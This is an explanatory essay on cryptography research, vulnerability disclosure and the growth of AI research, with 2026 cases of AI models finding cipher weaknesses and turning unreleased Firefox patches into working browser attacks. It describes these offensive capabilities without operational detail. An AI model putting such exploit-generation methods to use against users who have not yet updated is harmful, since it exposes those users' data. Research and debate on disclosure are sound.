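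AI may make that skill less scarce. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response but also to help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against a large AI-assisted biological attack. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures include restricting access to sensitive information and weapon materials, and watching for signs of misuse. RAND also treats preparing for outbreaks as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain from releasing a disease that the target can quickly contain.

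## University cryptographers since 1976

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove that it is genuine. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long secret number, can read it. Banks, messaging apps and software updates all depend on such methods. Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in them. Many researchers both design ciphers and attack them, so it is hard to classify newcomers as adding to the hazard or to the safeguard.

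Until the mid-1970s, most experts in cryptography worked for intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. These agencies broke foreign codes and protected their own governments' messages. IBM also had a research group, but outsiders had little to read apart from histories and old manuals.

### Public keys

With older ciphers, the sender and the recipient needed the same key, so they had to exchange it secretly beforehand. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that others were listening to. They also proposed giving each person a public key and a private key. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could read it. The holder could also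 sign a message with the private key, and anyone could check the signature with the public key.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical way to do both, known as RSA. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number.

GCHQ mathematicians had found much the same methods by 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. If Diffie and Hellman had worked on something else, someone else would probably have published within a few years, since Ralph Merkle had worked out a related scheme as a student at Berkeley. But without any academic researchers, the public might have waited decades for these methods.

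Computer scientists and mathematicians quickly took up cryptography. They held the first annual Crypto conference in 1981, and their international association now runs three large conferences a year and several specialist ones. The association's online archive received fewer than 100 papers in 2000 and about 2,000 in 2023, although part of that growth came from authors getting used to posting their work online.

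### The dispute with the NSA

The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt better ciphers and become harder to spy on. It also feared that published attacks would expose weaknesses in ciphers the United States used. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote as a private citizen to the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, warning that such publications might break weapons export rules. Hellman still spoke at a conference that October, and he presented his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

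In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it within months after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In February 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed one under which authors could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented.

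Some authors took part in the voluntary arrangement, but nobody could enforce it and it faded during the 1980s. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, but someone gave a copy to an activist, who posted it online. Voluntary censorship of fission research had worked much better in 1940, during a war and when only a few laboratories could do the work. Cryptographers in the 1980s worked in many countries and had civilian customers.

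In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could export. It dropped most of these limits in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the deliberately weakened ciphers, which put users at risk.

The NSA also gained from the open research. Bruce Schneier recalls in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) that a former employee told him many of the agency's cryptographers kept his textbook by their desks in the 1990s. They could consult it but not cite it.

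### How public attacks improve a cipher

A cipher that nobody has broken may simply be one that nobody competent has tried to break. Cryptographers therefore treat failed attacks as evidence of strength, and collect that evidence in a fairly regular way:

1. Designers publish the whole method and keep only the keys secret.
2. Other researchers attack it, often starting with simplified versions.
3. A successful attack earns its author a publication and a reputation, so skilled people are willing to spend years trying.
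4. The organisers of a competition reject or repair the designs that fail.
5. Companies and governments adopt a survivor, and researchers go on attacking it.

Publishing an attack on a cryptosystem before anyone uses it harms almost nobody, because there are no secrets to expose. Once people have adopted the system, the same attack could help a thief until every user has switched to another.

An earlier American cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, shows what can happen when a cipher is developed less openly. IBM designed it and the NSA helped revise it, without publishing the reasons for its choices. Diffie and Hellman objected that the key was too short, and in 1998 a campaign group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Others suspected the NSA of weakening the cipher's internal design, but that part was unusually strong. Academics discovered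 why around 1990, when they published an attack that DES resisted well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known of the attack in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal cryptographic standards, replaced DES through an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It later used a similar process for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attack by a large quantum computer. Such a computer could break RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, both widely used public-key methods. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that today's machines are still too small and error-prone to do this, but recent results may bring the threat closer.

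| | AES | Post-quantum methods |
|---|---|---|
| Call for entries | 1997 | 2016 |
| Entries accepted | 15 | 69 |
| Last large cut | 5 finalists (1999) | 7 finalists and 8 alternates (2020) |
| First standards | 2001 | 2024 |

Teams from 12 countries entered NIST's competition to design the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and attacked one another's designs. Cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry on the day its designers presented it. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000, and the NSA later approved it for top secret information. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that AES has so far withstood every significant attack, including extensive unpublished testing by the NSA.

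**Post-quantum methods.** In July 2022 NIST chose its first four methods and kept four others, including SIKE, for further study. Within weeks two researchers in Leuven, Belgium, published an attack that recovered SIKE keys in about an hour on a single processor core. Earlier that year another researcher had broken one of the finalists, Rainbow, over a weekend on a laptop, but NIST had not adopted either method. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on some real web traffic in 2019, but always together with an established method, so the later attack did not expose those users.

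The failure of SIKE is reassuring about the competition but less so about the surviving methods. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE since it was proposed 11 years earlier. Green thinks that too few people have analysed the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography, even those behind older methods such as RSA, for anyone to be sure that no better attack exists. More cryptanalysts would therefore still have been useful decades after the influx began.

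### Old ciphers, criminals and Rogaway's criticism

Publishing an attack does not remove the weak method from use. Researchers broke MD5, a method for checking that files are genuine, in 2004. Eight years later, analysts found that the makers of the Flame spyware had exploited MD5 to make their program look like Microsoft software. Part of the problem is that software is repaired slowly, but a cipher can also be built into equipment that nobody can update.

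Standards bodies can ignore warnings too. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that its designer could have kept a hidden way to predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so.

Encryption protects criminals as well as their victims. Two cryptographers warned in 1996 that extortionists could use public-key cryptography to lock people's files and demand money for the key. Such ransom payments exceeded $1 billion in 2023, by one industry estimate. Police can sometimes get around encryption. In 2020, French and Dutch officers infiltrated EncroChat, a phone network popular with criminals, and the operation led to more than 6,500 arrests. Still, the 1976 discoveries clearly did lasting harm, which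 has to be weighed against the theft and spying that encryption prevents, most of which leaves no record.

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued that academics in his field had mostly chosen problems that interested one another or served companies and governments, and had neglected ordinary people's privacy. Snowden's leaks had shown that, after nearly four decades of open research, governments were collecting communications on an enormous scale. Rogaway wanted cryptographers to accept the kind of social responsibility that some physicists had accepted after the atomic bomb.

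In 2016 WhatsApp weakened part of this criticism by giving about a billion users encryption that the company itself could not undo, using methods descended from Diffie and Hellman's. But engineers outside universities did much of the work to turn those methods into a usable product. Encrypting messages also does not hide who contacted whom and when. In 1981 David Chaum had proposed a way to hide this information, and Rogaway complained that mainstream cryptographers had done little with it. Rogaway's argument suggests that a growing field can neglect the safeguards people most need, though it does not show that academic research made surveillance worse.

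### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found. The more important one was on HAWK, a signature method well advanced in a NIST competition. It roughly halved HAWK's security as cryptographers measure it. HAWK's designers could restore that security by doubling the key size, but the method's main attraction was efficiency, so Green thinks NIST is now very unlikely to adopt it. The other attack slightly improved on a 2013 attack on a simplified version of AES and did not threaten the real cipher.

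According to Cryptography Engineering, the HAWK attack combined well-known techniques more thoroughly than people had, with little expert guidance. The open process worked much as it had with SIKE. Anthropic also worked with academics in Switzerland and Israel on CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes it as a way for others to measure how well AI models attack ciphers. People still have to check many of the results, because models also produce convincing attacks that do not work.

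Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle processors in September to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the second record in 16 days. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, though keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013, so anyone still exposed had over a decade to change. The new research could hurt those users, but it also gives them a stronger reason to switch.

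On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the 2024 post-quantum standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that, against the versions in use, the attack is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves far too slow to be practical. Two weeks before publication, the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the government. A newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers also assessed the work and thought it reasonable to expect improvements.

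Unlike HAWK, ML-KEM is already in wide use. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) notes that most web servers and browsers support it. He advises users to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is more likely to expose their data than the attack is. NIST has chosen a backup, HQC, that relies on different mathematics.

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about unpublished discoveries affecting some systems in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

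Otto connected the advice with Anthropic's attack on the new standards, but an attack on those standards would have been an odd reason to adopt them faster. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained that the announcement referred to other weaknesses, which each had found while testing unreleased models. Alspach (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* that the post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies did not name the affected systems. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the discoveries break anything or only weaken some assumptions. The September and November reassurances about 2048-bit RSA came before this disclosure, so they may need revising.

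The advice for moving to quantum-resistant encryption begins with listing where an organisation uses cryptography, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Replacing that cryptography takes much longer than listing it. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Even a fast migration cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

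The earlier influx of academic cryptographers helped a great deal. Academics began preparing replacements for older methods because of quantum computers, and those replacements were ready when AI systems found weaknesses in the older methods. Without these replacements, the NSA would have had much less to recommend. But AI can speed up the discovery of weaknesses more than the replacement of old equipment, so systems may stay exposed for longer even if the new standards hold.

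### A second dispute over publication

The NSA is now considering tighter limits than those of 1981. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says the proposals include requiring security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry and letting the agency see significant findings first. According to the report's anonymous sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already paused AI-assisted cryptography research at the NSA's request. It is unclear whether the proposals would become binding.

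A short delay is easier to justify than the NSA's general fear of publication in the 1970s, because the weaknesses reportedly affect systems in use and a delay could let critical systems move to new methods before attackers learned the details. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work.

But two companies found weaknesses separately, so others could too. By one estimate in the Reuters report, Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. The security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A long pause would also stop American companies from using their best models to test the replacements. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified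 it.

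## People who search for software flaws

Intruders more often get into a computer through a mistake in ordinary software than by breaking a good cipher, which is usually harder. Such mistakes, called vulnerabilities, can let an intruder read files or run programs. Thousands of people now search for them. Some report what they find so that the software's maker can repair it, while others sell it to governments or use it themselves.

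### From mistake to repair

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that supported up to two thirds of web traffic in 2014. It let outsiders read scraps of a server's memory, which could include passwords. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that the flaw lay in the code for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other. In April 2014 OpenSSL's developers announced the flaw and published a patch, which everyone who ran an affected server had to install. Within days, somebody used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

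Attackers and defenders had learned of the flaw from the announcement at the same time. Even an unannounced patch gives clues about the flaw, because it shows what the developers changed. Both sides need to know where the flaw is. The outcome depends on who finds out first, how quickly the developers fix it and how quickly users install the fix.

Researchers have long argued about when to publish the flaws they find. In the 1990s some of them lost patience with companies that ignored their reports and began publishing flaws immediately. Today most first give the maker time, often 90 days, to prepare a patch. A flaw the maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day.

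### Rewards and rival buyers

Companies attracted many more searchers by paying for reports. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, trace these "bug bounty" programmes to the browser company Netscape in 1995. They studied Firefox and Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser. Outsiders sent 48 percent of Chromium's 25,358 valid security reports between 2008 and 2022, and 30 percent of Firefox's 6,066 between 2012 and 2022. In the versions that ordinary people use, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in Chromium and 413 in Firefox.

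The Pentagon launched its own programme in 2016. Google paid nearly $12 million to more than 600 researchers in 2024, an average of roughly $20,000 each. HackerOne, which runs programmes for other organisations, said its customers paid researchers $81 million in the year to mid-2025.

Without these programmes, the companies' own staff would have found some of the same flaws. But Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders reported noticeably different types of flaw from those staff found, so the rewards bought some extra protection. The flaws outsiders reported also differed from those attackers were using, which suggests that the companies could direct the reward money better.

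Other buyers often pay more than software makers do. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a complete way into an iPhone. Apple doubled its top reward the next year, to $2 million. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), reports that one firm said its prices were three to five times those on the public list of Zerodium, another broker. Brokers' prices are not quite comparable with software makers' rewards, because brokers want a finished, reliable attack, which may combine several flaws, and expect the seller to keep it secret.

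Some customers are police forces. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the American firm Exodus supplied a police force with an unreported flaw in Firefox. A court may have approved the police's use of the flaw, but other Firefox users remained exposed to it.

People who find flaws move between employers as easily as the flaws do. RAND's data came from a private research group that sold attacks to governments, and Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* notes that many of the group's members had worked for governments.

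A more troubling example is Project Raven, a secret hacking unit in Abu Dhabi that served the United Arab Emirates. Reuters revealed in 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked there. Its targets included suspected militants, but also journalists, human rights activists and officials of rival governments. Lori Stroud, who had worked at the NSA, said that managers first described the job to her as defending Emirati networks, then told her in a second briefing that this was a cover story. In 2021 three former members agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges.

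The American government had trained these people partly to protect its own networks and could not control what they did with their skills later. But the Emirates also bought ready-made spyware from abroad, and would probably have spied on many of the same targets without the Americans' help, though perhaps less effectively.

### Does searching make software safer?

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, questioned whether searching for flaws did any good. Every announcement of a flaw leads to some break-ins on computers whose owners have not installed the patch. Honest searchers are supposed to make up for this by using up the supply of flaws before attackers reach them. But if a program contains an enormous number of flaws, removing a few dozen makes little difference because attackers will find others.

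Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of flaws was running out. If it was, people should find fewer in a given version of a program as it ages. He saw no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0, and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. He admitted the data were poor. He suggested moving some effort from searching for flaws to educating users and improving the response to known flaws.

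In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* answered him with better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for their attention to security, and used its full history of code changes to work out when each of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years had entered the code. Eighty-seven had been there since the start of the study, and reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. One statistical model estimated that, by the end, people had found about two thirds of all the flaws present at the start.

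This is decent evidence that a supply of flaws can run down, though slowly. Half of the original flaws that people found had lasted at least 2.6 years. Nobody recorded how many people were searching, so part of the decline could reflect waning interest. OpenBSD was also a favourable case.

Later research also found mixed results. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws from Firefox. Both programs became safer with age, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* describes a broader comparison that found no general rise or fall in security mistakes across projects, although individual projects had strong trends. Searchers remove old flaws while programmers add new ones, and which happens faster depends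 on the project.

OpenSSL had its own small influx of talent after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes a month as before, had found and fixed 91 flaws, and had simplified the code. The number of known flaws rose sharply while the software improved, so a low count may only mean that few people have looked.

Larger crowds do seem to help. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 reward programmes on HackerOne. Each searcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a program before running out of ideas, but newcomers brought different skills and habits. The total number of flaws found grew faster than the number of searchers, whereas in most research each additional person contributes less. Part of this pattern may arise because generous programmes and badly written software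 attract more searchers.

Searchers also moved on quickly. The rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the rate after ten weeks was about 40 percent of the rate after one week. Searchers left for newer programmes even though later finds in old ones paid better on average. So even if the number of searchers grows, old software, which many people still use, may not get steady attention.

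### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument depends on the rate of rediscovery, meaning the chance that somebody else will find a flaw that one person already knows about. Suppose a researcher is the first to find one. Call the harm that follows a public announcement C<sub>pub</sub>, and the extra harm criminals do if they find the flaw first and use it secretly C<sub>priv</sub>. If *p* is the chance that criminals will find it, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

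*p* × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>.

In an online exchange in 2004, a critic said that in his experience, people searching for software flaws tended to find the same ones. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough. In 2017, two groups published estimates of how often this happens, and their estimates seemed to disagree.

The lower estimate came from RAND, which examined 207 flaws and attacks that the private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a conference talk on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon reported that outsiders had found and made public 0.87 percent of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent over the full 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The head of Exodus told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year.

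Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported to software makers, and counted how many had come in from at least two separate sources:

| Software | Flaws | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

In their first version, from July 2017, they gave higher rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox because they had wrongly counted some repeat reports from the same source. They also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the American government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they dropped that calculation from the revised version. Atefi and colleagues later found rates of 8.6 percent for Chromium and 9.3 percent for Firefox in the versions ordinary people use.

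The two estimates measure different things. People who report to the same company often use similar tools on the same code, so they are likely to find the same flaws, and in Chrome and Android more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. RAND's group was looking for flaws that would stay secret. RAND could also see only the rediscoveries that became public, so a flaw that a foreign intelligence service found and kept secret still counted as undiscovered. The true rediscovery rate for flaws that matter to attackers is probably above RAND's figure, but nobody knows by how much.

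Suppose that announcing a flaw leads to 1,000 break-ins because many users are slow to install the patch. If criminals find the flaw first, they secretly break into 500 computers, and another 1,000 break-ins follow once the flaw becomes public. Now suppose that automatic updates cut the break-ins after an announcement to 50.

| | Slow installation | Fast installation |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins if the researcher reports the flaw | 1,000 | 50 |
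| Expected break-ins if the researcher keeps quiet, *p* = 5.7% | 86 | 31 |
| Expected break-ins if the researcher keeps quiet, *p* = 12.7% | 191 | 70 |
| Reporting is better if *p* is above | 67% | 9% |

When users install fixes slowly, keeping a flaw secret is clearly better at either rediscovery rate. When they install fixes quickly, secrecy is better only at RAND's lower rate, and even then a flaw that stays in use for two years has about an 11 percent chance of rediscovery, which is enough to justify reporting it. The speed of installation therefore matters at least as much as the rediscovery rate the two groups were trying to measure.

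The example treats all break-ins as equally harmful, which understates the benefit of reporting. Secret attackers choose valuable targets, as Project Raven did. If each secret break-in did ten times as much damage as a public one, the threshold under slow installation would drop from 67 to 17 percent. Rescorla thought secret use would usually come to light within about a month, but if RAND or even Exodus is right about how long flaws last, secret use can go on for much longer.

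When more attackers look for flaws, each flaw is more likely to be found by a second person, so reporting flaws becomes more valuable.

Governments face the same choice when their own agencies find flaws. The United States has a review process for deciding which ones to disclose, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even honest reviewers would seldom vote to disclose. But flaws kept secret can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools stolen from the NSA. That May, the WannaCry program used one of them to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, so protecting those hospitals required no further discovery.

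Patches hurt attackers where people install them. RAND estimated that an American programme would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working.

### AI finds flaws faster than people install repairs

AI systems can now search for flaws on a larger scale than any crowd of people could. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and so was still there after both studies of that system. More than 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been repaired when Anthropic made the announcement.

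AI also seems likely to raise the rate of rediscovery. OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified code matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used network program. If several companies' models find the same flaws, attackers with similar models can find them too. That would strengthen the case for reporting flaws, as long as someone has time to handle the reports.

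Often nobody repairs a flaw after it is reported. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, who must check each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. The developers of curl, which transfers data in billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Rushing repairs is also risky, since about 7 percent of security repairs in open-source projects don't fully close the hole and nearly 5 percent cause other problems. AI may help with repairs too, as a 2025 competition suggested, but a person usually still has to approve the change.

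Flaws in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that ordinary people use took an average of 81 and 74 days, respectively, to repair after the first report, according to Atefi and colleagues. The repair then has to reach users. RAND found that minor updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems, whose owners may then wait for a convenient time to stop the machinery. In open-source software, anyone can often see the repair weeks before most users receive it.

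Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested how dangerous this delay has become by giving GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, access to Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Working offline and without human help, the model produced successful attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen files from a user who visited one of the model's web pages. The same approach failed against Chrome, though Epoch thinks a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

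The test shows what one model could do in a laboratory but does not measure how many criminals are doing the same. It still changes Rescorla's calculation. Turning a published repair into an attack used to take a skilled person a good deal of time, which gave some protection to users who were slow to update. As that protection shrinks, each announcement does more harm unless updates arrive faster. Keeping repairs secret would hardly work for open-source software, because its code is public.

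Evidence that AI was being used in real attacks had been growing before this test. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited AI companies' findings that criminals and government-linked groups were using the companies' tools. Bogaart and colleagues expect attacks on flaws that have a patch users haven't installed to increase as more capable models become available to download. Other browsers, phone operating systems and internet router software have similar delays.

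More searchers would do little to stop attacks of this kind, because somebody has already found and fixed the flaws. Users need to get the fixes sooner, but reward programmes pay people to report flaws, not to install updates.

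## The growth of AI research and the companies founded by people worried about it

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Their error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the next best entry. Companies began hiring people who could build these networks, and students followed the jobs. Most newcomers came out of interest or for the money, but a few came because they feared what AI might do, and some of those founded three of the field's leading companies.

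### Papers, graduates and the share working on safety

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics, counts roughly 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The number of people with new AI doctorates who took jobs in universities, companies or government in the United States and Canada rose from 154 in 2012 to 442 in 2024. The number of American master's graduates in AI software fields grew by 82 percent between 2022 and 2024.

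*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to identify safety research among 55,794 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | Other papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
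| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The number of other papers for every safety paper fell from about 300 in 2019 to 11 by 2026. But the number of other papers more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. Fewer than 8 percent of the 9,548 papers the conferences added over that time were about safety.

These shares depend heavily on definitions. In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Conference papers also omit much of the work on both sides, because safety researchers often publish in reports and blog posts, and companies keep much of their capability research secret. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only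 nine are about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to safety organisations or funders that the study tracked. The study found such a link for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could check, though it probably missed some. Most of the recent growth therefore seems to come from ordinary machine-learning researchers who took up safety topics, and many of them might have done so without any recruitment programme.

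### Pay, visas and the fall in computing enrolment

Pay at the top of the field rose to very high levels in 2025. Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, according to the *New York Times*. The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock-based pay that year at about $1.5 million per employee. In 2026, the prospect of stock market listings made shares in frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, even more attractive. By September, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

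Much of this money moved people between employers without adding anyone to the field. Meta, for example, hired many of its new researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. High pay probably affected where the best researchers worked more than how many researchers there were. It also meant that researchers who left a company over a disagreement about safety gave up more money.

Immigration policy mostly affects where people work. Foreigners on temporary visas earned 67 percent of master's degrees and 55 percent of doctorates in AI software fields at American universities in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 the American government revoked some student visas and introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. China created a new visa for young scientists and made AI lessons compulsory in schools. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had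 fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and about half of that fall came in the last year. A student who cannot get an American visa may well study AI elsewhere, and might then be less likely to work on safety, since Georgetown found that American institutions produced more safety research than those of any other country.

American students have also begun to turn away from computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows total enrolment almost unchanged in autumn 2026. But undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent, according to Business Standard's report on the same data. Over two years, these programmes lost 18 percent of undergraduates and 27 percent of graduate students.

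At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, computer science enrolment rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive* (2026). Stanford awarded almost 14 percent fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025 (Bensen, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford*, 2026). Many students seem to be responding to a shortage of entry-level programming jobs, which AI has made worse.

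Frontier companies hire few new graduates compared with the size of these programmes, so the decline will probably have little effect on them for several years. If it continues, both sides will eventually have fewer people to recruit, though AI systems may be doing much of the research by then.

### Where an average newcomer goes

Of the 442 new doctorate holders in 2024, 288 went to companies. Almost as many did in 2022, and nearly all the increase since then has been in the number going to universities. Universities publish most AI papers but build few of the leading systems. Companies released 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI considered notable in 2025, and universities released one.

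An average newcomer is therefore much more likely to make AI more useful or capable than to make it safer. But useful work does not necessarily add much to the hazard. Healthcare and image processing are among the most common specialities, and a better program for reading X-rays does little to bring an uncontrollable AI closer. The people who most affect the hazard are a small fraction of the newcomers, concentrated in a few companies, some of which were founded partly out of fear of AI.

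### Three companies founded out of fear

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he called AI his "number one risk for this century". Hassabis and Legg met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by a nonprofit that worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested partly because he hoped to steer the company towards safety. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

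OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Earlier that year Altman had written to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly to gain some influence over its approach to safety. OpenAI later created a for-profit arm and took billions of dollars from Microsoft.

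In late 2020 Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's work on its language model GPT-3, left the company with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that gave safety higher priority. They argued that researchers need the most capable models to study the most serious dangers, and that a leading company can push its rivals towards better practices. Tallinn led the first investment round.

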